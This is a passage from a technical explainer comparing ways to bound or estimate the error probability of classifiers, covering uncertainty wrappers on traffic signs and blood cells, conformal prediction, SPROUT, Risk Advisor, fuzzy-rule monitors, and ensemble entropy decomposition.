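| Vote, naive rule | 0.0490 | 0.0434 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, opportune rule | 0.0481 | 0.0466 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Vote, worst-case rule | 0.0588 | 0.0488 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
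| Vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0346 | 0.0010 | 0 |

#### Why multiplication fails

Multiplying the uncertainties is correct only if errors in different images are independent. If they were, a majority vote over ten images, each with an error probability of 7.89%, would be wrong in at most about 0.055% of cases, because at least five of the ten outputs would have to be wrong. The observed rate of 3.69% is almost seventy times as high because the same rain, dirt or faded paint affects every image taken during the approach.

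The naive rule has another weakness when outputs disagree. If the model reads "50" in one image and "80" in the next, at least one output must be wrong. Yet if each output has an uncertainty of 5%, the rule still multiplies the two uncertainties to get 0.25%, the same as if the outputs had agreed.

Groß and colleagues also sorted each method's estimates into ten groups and compared them with the observed error rates. The naive rule was overconfident in almost every group, while the worst-case rule hardly ever was. The naive rule still had the better Brier score, so a developer who compared the two by that score alone would choose the more dangerous rule.

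The worst-case rule is safe but not very informative. Its score of 0.0588 is higher than the variance of 0.0526, so stating 5.57% for every output would have scored better. The opportune rule's overconfidence lies between that of the other two, because choosing the lowest estimate favours estimates that are too low.

#### Where the improvement came from

The Brier score fell from 0.0661 to 0.0356 through two effects. Voting alone reduced it to 0.0498, mainly because the system made fewer errors. The time-series factors accounted for the remaining 0.0142, slightly less than half of the total reduction. The best single factor achieved most of this second reduction, bringing the score to 0.0370, while the number of images on its own brought no improvement.

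Without these factors, the wrapper was poor at separating risky images from safe ones. In the single-image test, resolution was about 10% of the variance, compared with 34% for the time-series wrapper. The recorded image defects, such as rain, darkness and dirt, explained a small part of the errors. Whether the model's outputs agreed across several images was much more informative. This weakens the argument that a wrapper's main strength is information the model does not use, at least for this task.

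The result is still useful. The lowest bound, 0.72%, applied to 65.9% of the cases. The bounds showed no overconfidence in the test, so this group contained at most about 9% of all errors. The other third of the cases contained the rest and had an error rate of about 15% or more. In that third, the bound and the observed error rate typically differed by around 5 percentage points, so the bounds were overcautious mostly for outputs that were already doubtful.

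These results depend on test images that resemble the calibration images. The 392 test signs were new, but they came from the same benchmark, and the same program added the rain and dirt. Most of these conditions stayed constant within each series. The benchmark also supplies its images sorted by sign. In a real car, the tracking software might treat two neighbouring signs as one, and the votes for the first would then count towards the second.

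### Blood cells from 100 donors

The blood-cell study by Jöckel and colleagues used real measurements without artificial defects. Experts had labelled the cells by hand through gating, in which they plot the cells by the brightness of two markers, divide the plot into quadrants and assign a cell type to each quadrant. A small neural network for each of four cell types learned to reproduce these labels, and each network received its own wrapper.

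The baseline wrapper used only marker brightness. The other versions also used the network's output, and some added the density, homogeneity or percentile factors described earlier.

| Cell type | Variance | Baseline Brier score | Best Brier score | Factors in the best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphocytes | 0.00468 | 0.00311 | 0.00255 | brightness, density |
| B cells | 0.00182 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | brightness |
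| T cells | 0.00097 | 0.00048 | 0.00039 | brightness |
| Natural killer cells | 0.00656 | 0.00511 | 0.00429 | brightness, density, homogeneity |

The scores are much lower than for pedestrians or signs because the networks make far fewer errors, not because the wrappers are better. The best wrapper's score was 46% below the variance for lymphocytes and 35% below it for natural killer cells. Percentile ranks raised the score for natural killer cells to 0.0059, worse than the baseline.

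The B-cell figures look doubtful. A score of 0.00010 against a variance of 0.00182 would mean that the wrapper could identify almost every error from marker brightness. Since the network gives only two answers, one could correct most of its errors by reversing the answer in the leaves where they occur. A variance of 0.00018 would be more plausible, so the published figure may be a misprint. For T cells, the published unspecificity and unreliability add up to less than the Brier score.

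Overconfidence was much more noticeable here than in the traffic-sign test. In the best wrapper for natural killer cells, it made up 0.00024 of the 0.00055 unreliability (44%). If the cells were independent, bounds at 99% confidence should be too low in only about one leaf in a hundred, and nearly all of the unreliability should come from overly cautious bounds. The lower confidence level and smaller leaves may explain part of the difference from the other studies, and dependence between cells from the same donor is another likely cause.

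A wrapper with the same factors but only one tree had a slightly worse Brier score (0.00438 instead of 0.00429) but less than half the overconfidence. The one-tree version may well be the better choice for a medical test.

#### From single cells to cell counts

Doctors usually need to know what share of the cells belongs to each type. Jöckel and colleagues therefore added up the uncertainties of the individual cells. For lymphocytes, the lower limit is the number of cells that the network labels as lymphocytes, minus the expected number of wrong labels among them. The upper limit is the number of labelled lymphocytes plus the expected number that the network missed:

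L_min = Σ (1 − u), over all cells labelled as lymphocytes

L_max = number of cells labelled as lymphocytes + Σ u, over all other cells

In an invented sample of 65,000 cells, the network labels 20,000 as lymphocytes, each with an uncertainty of 1%. The other 45,000 cells each have an uncertainty of 0.4%. L_min is 19,800 and L_max is 20,180, so between 30.5% and 31.0% of the cells are lymphocytes.

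For a subtype such as natural killer cells, errors can occur at both stages. A cell's contribution to the lower limit is the certainty that it is a lymphocyte multiplied by the certainty that it is a natural killer cell. The upper limit adds the expected number of missed cells from both stages. Jöckel and colleagues then divide both limits by L_min, because doctors state the subtypes as shares of the lymphocytes.

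The published formula makes the lower end of the range slightly too high, because the smallest possible share requires the largest possible number of lymphocytes, L_max. Suppose the limits for natural killer cells in the same sample are 1,881 and 2,270. The formula gives a range from 9.5% to 11.5%, but dividing the lower limit by L_max gives 9.3%. The 99% confidence level also does not apply to these ranges, because it applies to each leaf's average over many samples, whereas the errors in one patient's sample may all be in the same direction.

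In most of the 34 test samples, the range contained the true share. Where the network's count was clearly wrong, the range tended to be wider, particularly in the direction of the true value. Wide ranges could therefore tell laboratory staff which samples to check. Three samples with problems in the natural killer cells called for three different responses:

| Sample | Cause | Sensible response |
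|---|---|---|
| 26 | experts had drawn the boundary inaccurately and the network was right | accept the network's result |
| 28 | two cell populations overlapped for the chosen markers | take new blood or use other markers |
| 18 | the network was wrong | sort the cells by hand |

The width of the range did not distinguish these causes, so someone had to look at the plots. In sample 18 the range was also too narrow to include the true share.

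Sample 26 also shows that the wrapper counts any disagreement between the network and the experts in its calibration data as an error, whoever is right. If the experts are wrong, the bound on the network's errors is higher than necessary. If the network has learned the experts' mistakes, those errors are missing from the calibration data and the bound can be too low.

### Evidence from other teams

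Kläs and Jöckel co-wrote all the studies described so far. They worked with specialists from another Fraunhofer institute on the blood-cell study, but no independent group appears to have replicated any of the results. The three studies from 2022 and 2023 compare wrappers mainly with other versions of wrappers or with rules for combining wrappers' estimates. None of the three includes the wrapped model's own confidence score as a baseline, although Jöckel and Kläs did compare wrappers with deep ensembles in 2021.

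In a project with the automotive engineering company IAV, Fraunhofer researchers applied the wrapper to one of IAV's existing AI components and trained IAV staff in workshops. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes the project but gives no error rates or scores. The project is evidence that another organisation could learn the method, but it doesn't show whether the resulting bounds were correct.

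Another team, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, describes a related tool called SPROUT in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (2026). Like an uncertainty wrapper, SPROUT surrounds a classifier without access to its internals. It calculates several measures of uncertainty and then accepts or rejects the classifier's output. The team tested it on 35 datasets with more than 20 classifiers, a much broader test than any of the wrapper studies, and published the software.

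SPROUT consistently rejected a significant portion of the wrong outputs, and in some cases all of them. This supports the idea that an external component can detect many of a model's errors. The result does not test the wrapper's bounds, because SPROUT does not provide an error probability with a confidence level. A monitor that rejects every output would also reject every wrong one, so the share of errors rejected is meaningful only alongside the share of correct outputs rejected.

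*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a method closer to the wrapper. All three researchers belong to a different Fraunhofer institute, the one for cognitive systems. Their method also estimates a separate failure rate for each situation, but it uses a fixed grid instead of a tree. Rain, wind and time of day, each divided into two values, give eight situations. Eight such factors would give 256, many of them with little data, whereas a tree splits only where the error rates differ.

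For each situation, the method counts successes and failures and reports how much of its assessment still rests on prior assumptions instead of data. With n observations and a prior weight W, that share is

W / (n + W)

The usual weight for two possible outcomes is 2, so the share is 20% after 8 observations and 0.2% after 998. If the situation is uncertain, the system divides each observation between the possibilities. When rain is 70% likely, a failure counts as 0.7 failures in rain and 0.3 in dry weather. This uses all the data but can blur the difference between the two situations, because some failures caused by rain count towards dry weather.

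Herd and colleagues tested the method on YOLOv12, a newer relative of the detector in the pedestrian studies, using BDD100K, a public collection of real driving images. They compared it with a single failure rate for all conditions and found that the single rate hid both situations in which the detector performed poorly and situations with too little data. This independently supports the reason for building wrappers, but it does not show that any particular wrapper's bounds are accurate.

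They also propose collecting evidence in shadow mode, in which a model runs in a vehicle and processes real images but does not influence the driving. Engineers could test a wrapper the same way by fixing its bounds beforehand, having people label a sample of the recorded images, and counting the errors in each leaf. Such a test would include real rain, imperfect sensors and tracking mistakes, none of which the pedestrian and traffic-sign studies covered in full.

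## How do conformal prediction and other external methods compare?

Several other methods also assess a finished model from the outside. Conformal prediction is the most similar to the uncertainty wrapper because it also has a statistical guarantee, but it gives a set of possible answers instead of an error bound for one answer. Others, such as SPROUT, Risk Advisor and a fuzzy-rule monitor for driving, try to detect outputs that are probably wrong.

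### Split conformal prediction step by step

In the common "split" version, developers set aside labelled calibration cases that they did not use to train the model. As an invented example, suppose they have nine images of nine different signs and want sets that contain the right sign 80% of the time. For each image, they take the softmax score that the network gave to the true sign and subtract it from one. In order of size, the results are

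0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70, 0.95

The last image is the worst, because the network gave the true sign a score of only 0.05. The developers then pick one of these values as a threshold. For n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, it is the m-th smallest value, where

m = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here m is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.70. From then on, the set for a new image contains every sign whose softmax score is at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30:

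| New image | Score for "50" | Score for "80" | Score for "30" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | {50} |
| Blurred | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | {50, 80} |

The method works because, if the new image comes from the same population as the nine calibration images, its value for the true sign is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The set misses the true sign only if that value comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%.

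*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this property marginal coverage. If Y is the true answer and C(X) the set for input X, then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model or the shape of the data distribution. According to the blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The method also places no formal requirements on the score, which the post calls unintuitive. A poor score makes the sets less useful, but the guarantee still holds. With random scores, for example, an 80% set for the 43 sign types of the German benchmark would contain about 34 signs.

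### The exchangeability assumption

The rank argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. If conditions change after calibration, the new case may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that conformal sets can then lose their coverage.

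Repeated images of one sign also violate the assumption. Suppose developers have ten images of each of nine signs and want 95% coverage. With 90 cases, the formula selects the 87th smallest value. If all ten images of a sign have the same value, this is the value of the worst of the nine signs. A tenth sign has a 10% chance of being worse, so the real coverage is 90%. Choosing one image per sign solves this problem, as it does for a leaf bound, but nine cases are too few for a useful 95% set. The formula would require the tenth smallest of nine values, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to contain every possible sign to be safe.

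### Coverage on average and within a group

Marginal coverage is an average over all inputs. If 90% of images show clear weather and the sets contain the right sign in 93% of those but only 63% of the rainy ones, overall coverage is still 90%:

0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%

Users would prefer conditional coverage, which means coverage of at least 90% for every possible input. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that prediction sets with the right average coverage may be useless in the cases where a clinician most needs an uncertainty estimate. The paper approximates conditional coverage by aiming for coverage at each level of the classifier's confidence and for each rank the classifier gives the true answer.

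A simpler remedy, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to choose a separate threshold for each group. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) tested it on numerical predictions with a target coverage of 90%. Within groups, the coverage of the ordinary methods was sometimes far above or below the target, while that of the Mondrian versions centred on it. Developers can choose the groups badly, however. If they group cases by estimated uncertainty and the estimate is poor, cases with very different risks end up in the same group.

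*Group Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration* (Melki, 2023) uses groups that are closer to the leaves of a wrapper's tree. The task is to tell crops from weeds in photographs, and the groups come from recorded environmental and climatic conditions, which serve the same purpose as quality factors. A wrapper's tree also has to find the groups, whereas Mondrian conformal prediction starts with predefined ones.

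### Guarantees from small calibration sets

Dividing the data into groups leaves fewer calibration cases in each, which exposes another weakness of the standard guarantee. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, but a developer has only one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the true coverage varies from sample to sample. The work was motivated by engineering models, for instance in aircraft design, where some regions of an aircraft have very little data.

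They show that with independent cases the true coverage C follows a beta distribution:

C ~ Beta(m, n − m + 1)

With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, about 46% of conformal predictors have a true coverage below 90%, and about 10% are below 86%. With 1,000 cases, most predictors have a true coverage within about one percentage point of the target.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues therefore propose a guarantee with two percentages, a minimum coverage C_min and a confidence level CL:

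P(C ≥ C_min) ≥ CL

For a minimum of 90% at 95% confidence, the threshold moves from the 91st to the 96th smallest of the 100 values. This makes the sets larger, and users who find them too large have to accept a lower minimum or a lower confidence level.

This is essentially the wrapper's binomial calculation in reverse. It starts with the permitted error probability and gives the number of calibration cases the sets may miss, which is four out of 100 in this example. Standard conformal prediction can offer 99.9% coverage on average with 999 calibration cases, but 99.9% confidence that coverage is at least 99.9% requires 6,905. A wrapper needs the same number of cases, all error-free, to bound the error probability at 0.1% with that confidence.

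### A set of answers or a bound on one answer

The sets from conformal prediction and the error bounds from an uncertainty wrapper suit different decisions. Given the set {50, 80}, a car can obey the lower of the two possible speed limits. An output of "speed limit 50" with a 30% bound on the error probability shows how doubtful the answer is, but not what else the sign might show.

A 90% prediction set can't be converted directly into a 10% error bound for a single answer, because when the set contains only one sign, that sign can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose a fifth of all images get large sets that always contain the right sign, and the rest get a single sign that is right 87.5% of the time. Average coverage is 90%, but the single answers are wrong in 12.5% of cases.

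One could also estimate the error probability by raising the coverage level until a second sign enters the set. For the blurred image in the example, the set is {50} at 70% coverage and {50, 80} at 80%, which suggests an error probability of about 30%. But the 70% is an average over all images, and predictions for blurred ones may be wrong more often.

In 2023, Jöckel and colleagues compared wrappers with conformal prediction. Their baseline was an in-model method, a type that offers no probabilistic guarantee (deep ensembles are one example). They tested the methods on two tasks, giving an error probability for a single answer and giving a set of answers. They also combined a wrapper with conformal prediction.

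For single answers, the wrapper's estimates were the most reliable. This is unsurprising because, as the researchers note, conformal prediction was not designed for the task. For sets of answers, the combined method had better conditional coverage and adaptivity than the others. An adaptive method gives small sets for easy inputs and larger ones for hard inputs. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) explains that always giving five answers could achieve the required coverage but would not be adaptive.

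The same paper warns that adaptivity and small set size often conflict, so a method that ranks first for adaptivity may still give larger sets than a user wants. The wrapper's own developers made the comparison. Still, the result suggests that a developer can combine the two methods, since the information a wrapper collects about the situation can also improve conformal sets.

### SPROUT: nine measures and one decision

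Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, presented the first version of SPROUT, which bases its decision to accept or reject an output on nine measures:

| What SPROUT examines | Measures |
|---|---|
| The classifier's scores | highest score; how evenly the scores are spread |
| The input | values outside their usual range; how well a network can reconstruct the input |
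| Other classifiers | uncertainty of a simple Bayesian classifier; agreement with one checker, with several, or with classifiers trained on parts of the data |
| Similar training examples | whether the classifier gives them the same label |

A second model, the adjudicator, turns these measures into a decision. For tabular data, it is a random forest of 30 trees, trained on more than 13 million outputs from a range of datasets and classifiers, each marked as correct or wrong. It takes only the measures as input, not the original data, so developers can reuse it for a new task without retraining it. Most of the measures still need some training data from that task.

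The results varied widely, as three cases show, each scaled to 1,000 outputs:

| Classifier and data | Wrong without SPROUT | Wrong outputs passed on | Outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, network attacks (SDN20) | 226 | 0 | 226 |
| Decision tree, network attacks (UNSW-NB15) | 148 | 74 | about 124 |
| AlexNet, photographs of food | 167 | 33 | at least 134 |

In the first case, SPROUT rejected almost all the wrong outputs and almost no correct ones. In the second, it rejected half of the wrong outputs along with about 50 correct ones, so only 60% of the outputs it rejected were wrong. The error rate among the outputs it accepted was still 8.4%, down from 14.8%.

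The food result comes from the 2026 version, in which Khokhar and colleagues added networks designed for images and classifiers that learn without labels. SPROUT rejected nearly all wrong outputs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images, but helped little with flowers and facial expressions. It cut the errors of the classifiers that learn without labels by at least half.

SPROUT's adjudicator gave the most importance to agreement with the checkers, which are other classifiers. For labelled tables, this agreement accounted for about 87% of the total importance of the adjudicator's measures, and the classifier's own scores for about 6%. For images, the shares were 59% and 33%. Groß and colleagues had similarly found that, for traffic signs, agreement between successive images was more informative than rain or dirt. With SPROUT, classification took about four times as long for labelled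 tables and about five times as long for images, which could be too slow for a car.

### Another method called an uncertainty wrapper

The name "uncertainty wrapper" also refers to an unrelated method. Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2020), in *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability*, wanted to judge commercial text-analysis services whose internals and training data are secret. Their wrapper treats the service's output y, a list of probabilities, as the centre of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such lists:

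Dir(βy)

A neural network reads the same text and estimates β, which controls the spread. If the service gives a sentiment a probability of 0.5, the values drawn from the distribution typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.20 when β is 5 and by about 0.11 when β is 20.

The program draws many lists and calculates an uncertainty score from them, and the user rejects outputs whose score is too high. One of the two proposed scores is the share of draws whose top answer is not the most frequent one. The other is the entropy of the averaged draws. With enough draws, the average equals the service's own output y, whatever β is, so this score adds no information to that output. Mena and colleagues report that the scores correlated strongly with wrong classifications, but neither score is an upper bound on the error probability.

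### Risk Advisor: separating the causes from outside

Risk Advisor, a method from 2023, estimates how likely a black-box classifier is to fail and why it might do so. It runs the trained classifier on labelled data, records which outputs are wrong, and trains an ensemble of boosted decision trees to predict these errors.

Each member of the group gives its own error probability. Let H(p) be the entropy of a probability p, which is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit when p is 50%. A standard way to split the uncertainty is

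total = H(average of all p)

aleatoric = average of all H(p)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

If two ensemble members both output a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. This might happen with a sign whose paint has worn off. If one outputs 5% and the other 95%, the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but 0.71 bits of it are epistemic. Such disagreement is typical of inputs that were rare in the training data.

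High aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to leave the decision to a person, while high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more examples of that kind. A further score, for model uncertainty, indicates whether the classifier may be too simple for its task, for instance because it separates two classes with a straight line where the border is curved. A wrapper's leaf bound does not separate these sources of uncertainty, so developers could learn more from Risk Advisor about what to repair.

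Risk Advisor's scores come without a confidence level. It also learns from the classifier's errors on the data used to train the classifier, which Kläs and Sembach advise against for wrappers. A network that has nearly memorised those examples makes few errors on them, so Risk Advisor's trees may learn too little about the network's errors on new inputs.

### Fuzzy rules for driving conditions

Like decision trees, the rules in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) are a readable way to describe when a camera model fails. They compare the current conditions with a typical example, called a prototype. One prototype is a city street in clear weather during the day, with an image contrast of 0.67, and its rule predicts no error. An engineer can look at a matching photograph to see what the rule means.

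Cases similar to a prototype form a "datacloud". A case with conditions o belongs to the cloud around prototype p to the degree

μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where ‖o − p‖ is the distance between the two and σ describes the width of the cloud. Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.2 at twice that distance. There is no sharp border, unlike between the leaves of a tree. The algorithm can also update its clouds when new data arrive or when developers retrain the camera model.

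Salvi and colleagues use the rules in two ways. During development, the clouds with few errors show the conditions in which the camera model is reliable. On the road, the monitor predicts whether the current output is wrong, and so whether to trust it. On recordings of real driving, the monitor improved safety more than the existing monitors in the comparison, without making the system unavailable more often.

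For each cloud, the researchers also calculate an error rate γ and a margin for sampling error:

Δ = v √(γ(1 − γ) / n)

Here n is the number of cases in the cloud and v comes from the normal distribution. Adding the margin to the error rate gives an upper limit similar to a leaf bound, but the formula is unsafe when errors are rare. For 5 errors in 1,000 cases, it gives an upper limit of 1.2% at 99.9% confidence, compared with 1.6% from the exact Clopper-Pearson formula. If a cloud contains no errors, γ is zero and so is the margin, which makes the upper limit 0% even after only 20 cases, where the exact bound would be 29%. The error rates also come from the same cases that shaped the groups, as in an uncalibrated tree. Counting errors on fresh cases and using the exact formula is a simple fix for both problems.

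### Turning a score into a bound

The same remedy works for the other methods because the guarantee comes from counting errors on fresh, representative data, regardless of how a method sorts its cases.

| Method | Output | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty wrapper | bound on the error probability of one answer | for each leaf, at a stated confidence |
| Conformal prediction | set of answers | coverage on average or for each group |
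| SPROUT | reject decision | none |
| Dirichlet wrapper | score, used to reject outputs | none |
| Risk Advisor | separate scores for different causes | none |
| Fuzzy-rule monitor | reject decision, plus an error rate for each cloud | approximate margin only |

Suppose developers run a finished SPROUT monitor on new, independent cases from the target application scope. If it accepts 3,000 outputs and all of them are correct, the error probability of accepted outputs is at most 0.23% at 99.9% confidence. This bound applies to the average across all accepted outputs, including those from both rainy and sunny conditions.

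Developers could add SPROUT's measures to a wrapper's tree as quality factors. CART could then separate rainy images on which several networks agree from those on which they disagree, and calibration would give each group its own bound. The car would have to run the additional networks for every image, so developers would first have to check whether the bounds would fall enough to justify the extra computing time.

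## How do Bayesian and ensemble methods compare?

Deep ensembles also run several networks on every image, but the networks are part of the model itself. Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout obtain several predictions from a single network. With all three methods, developers look at how much the predictions differ, and a common formula splits the total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Unlike the wrapper, this split does not bound the probability of an error, and researchers disagree about how well it works.

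### Several predictions for one image

An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it gives one list of softmax scores per image. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead. Developers choose a distribution p(w) before training, called the prior, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w)

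Weights that explain the training labels well become more probable. To classify an image x, the program draws M sets of weights from the new distribution, runs the network with each set and averages the results:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly for a network with millions of weights, so developers approximate it. The Laplace approximation, for example, places a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of an ordinary trained network. According to *JUCAL*, the averaged probabilities would be calibrated if the prior were true, but the prior is often unknown or wrong.

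Monte Carlo dropout is simpler. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during operation, and passes the same image through the network several times. Each pass uses a different part of the network, so the scores vary.

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, consists of several networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) explains that such networks reach different solutions, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty that the training data do not resolve. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020), a study of methods for autonomous vehicles, concludes that ensembles tend to outperform dropout in accuracy and uncertainty estimation.

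The drawback of ensembles is that training time and memory grow in proportion to the number of members, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ensembles have only five to ten members for this reason. Dropout avoids both increases but still needs several passes per image.

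A car can avoid an ensemble's extra computing time, though not its extra memory, because it sees each sign many times. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) proposes running one member per image and switching to another for the next. With five members and ten images of a sign, each member would classify two images. The outputs then differ partly because the members differ and partly because the view of the sign changes.

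Two methods with names similar to "uncertainty wrapper" process such sets of predictions further. Sultana, Yorke-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification*, convert the outputs of a Bayesian neural network into belief functions, which can give weight to a group of answers without dividing it among them. The method in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) turns the predictions of a Bayesian network or an ensemble into a lower and an upper probability for each class. Neither is an uncertainty wrapper in the Fraunhofer sense, since both need a model that gives several predictions.

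### Splitting the entropy

The usual split for ensembles is the one that Risk Advisor applies to its decision trees. It starts from the entropy of the averaged prediction. For a list of probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Let pₘ be the prediction of ensemble member m and p̄ the average of all M predictions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a member is from the average:

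D(pₘ ‖ p̄) = Σₖ pₘₖ log₂(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ)

One can write the logarithm of the fraction as a difference and average over the members. Since the average of the pₘₖ is p̄ₖ, the result is

(1/M) Σₘ D(pₘ ‖ p̄) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Rearranging gives the split:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ D(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The left side is the total. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which measures how undecided the members are on average. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much they disagree. In a Bayesian network, it is how much learning the right weights would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the answer.

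Researchers treat the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, because it remains even when the weights are known, and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or unsure of her 20% estimate because she has little data.

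### Two ways to reach 50/50

Suppose the ten members of an ensemble classify a sign as "50" or "80". In case A, every member assigns each answer a probability of 50%. In case B, five members assign 100% to "50" and the other five assign 100% to "80".

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy ("aleatoric") | 1 bit | 0 bits |
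| Mutual information ("epistemic") | 0 bits | 1 bit |

*JUCAL* compares case A to doctors who all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and case B to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. A developer might respond to case A by fitting a better camera and to case B by collecting more training images.

The car, however, has to choose a speed now. If the averages are calibrated, "50" is wrong half the time in both cases, so a wrapper's bound would be at least 50% either way. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* acknowledges that the source of uncertainty might be irrelevant to someone who must decide.

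Entropy is not an error probability either, and the two can rank outputs differently. An average prediction of 60% for "50" and 40% for "80" has an entropy of 0.97 bits. With 70% for "50" and 15% each for "80" and "30", the entropy rises to 1.18 bits, even though the top answer is less likely to be wrong (30% instead of 40%). A control system with a rule such as "brake if the error probability exceeds 35%" would need the probabilities, not their entropy.

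### Why the split does not match the three sources

It is tempting to equate epistemic uncertainty with model fit and aleatoric uncertainty with input quality. Rain shows why this does not work, because it can cause errors in three ways:

| What the rain does | How the entropy split should classify it | What the wrapper does | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops hide the number on the sign | aleatoric | uses the rain leaf | a later image or a map |
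| The training data contain few rainy images | epistemic | uses the rain leaf | rainy training images |
| Developers excluded heavy rain from the scope | no fixed class | scope check fails, bound of 100% | testing and approval for rain |

The wrapper gives the same bound in the first two rows. If the model misreads 8% of signs in rain, the leaf's bound is just above 8% with enough calibration data, whether the cause is hidden numbers or missing training images. The split is meant to separate these causes, but it has no category for the third row. The spread of the predictions contains no information about whether a situation is inside the scope, because that depends on what developers decided and tested.

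Model fit also contains both kinds of uncertainty. Training on more pictures of a rare sign can prevent some errors, but it may not prevent those that occur because the network has too few parameters. The members of an ensemble usually share the same design, so they may make such errors together without disagreeing. Wimmer and colleagues count an unsuitable design as another source of epistemic uncertainty and note that researchers often leave it out of the analysis.

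Ensemble members can also agree outside the scope. On an American road, ten networks trained on German signs might all read a "50" and report 50 km/h, although the sign means miles per hour. A GPS check catches this case. But disagreement among the members can reveal a new sign design on a German road, which the GPS check would miss.

Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether more data reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on which data are added, which the textbook definition doesn't specify. Young's example has two kinds of situation, which one can picture as dry and rainy weather. A hidden fact determines the right answer in rain but has no effect in dry weather. A model trained only on dry examples has one bit of uncertainty about the rainy case, all of it mutual information. A single rainy example removes that uncertainty, while a million more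 dry examples leave it unchanged.

Young therefore distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty from two kinds of epistemic uncertainty, one that more of the same data would reduce and one that only data from elsewhere would reduce. Mixed data fall between these two kinds. If one image in 10,000 shows heavy rain, another 1,000 images from the same cars have only a 10% chance of including any heavy rain.

### The comparison on traffic signs

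In 2021 Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles on traffic signs, including under unfavourable conditions that models meet in practice, such as limited training data. Gerber and colleagues, a team that includes both researchers, report the study's conclusion that wrappers are especially beneficial under such conditions. They also credit wrappers with statistically sound estimates and better interpretability than in-model methods, but give no scores from the comparison.

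A plausible reason for the advantage is that a network can nearly memorise a small training set. Each ensemble member then gives high scores, and none has trained on the kinds of image missing from the set. A wrapper is less affected because it uses the finished model's error rate on separate calibration data. If a shortage of rainy training images raises the error rate in rain from 8% to 20%, the measured error rate on rainy calibration images will be about 20%.

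But the calibration cases also need labels. A team with 10,000 labelled images has to decide how many to keep for calibration, and the model cannot learn from those images. Comparing an uncalibrated ensemble with a calibrated wrapper therefore gives the wrapper extra information. A fairer test would fix the total number of labelled images and let both methods use the same calibration set.

Ensembles and wrappers also differ in practice, regardless of that test's result. An ensemble needs no list of quality factors, so its members may disagree about a sign with a sticker on it even if nobody anticipated stickers. But if the sticker causes every member to output "80", there is no disagreement to signal the error. Averaging the members' outputs can also reduce the number of errors, while a wrapper leaves the model's outputs unchanged. A manufacturer that buys a finished camera model can add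 a wrapper to it, but usually cannot train nine more copies to form an ensemble.

Wrappers also have the advantage of a readable decision tree, which shows which conditions led to an uncertainty estimate. This is hard to tell from an ensemble's output, such as a mutual information of 0.3 bits.

### What recalibration adds

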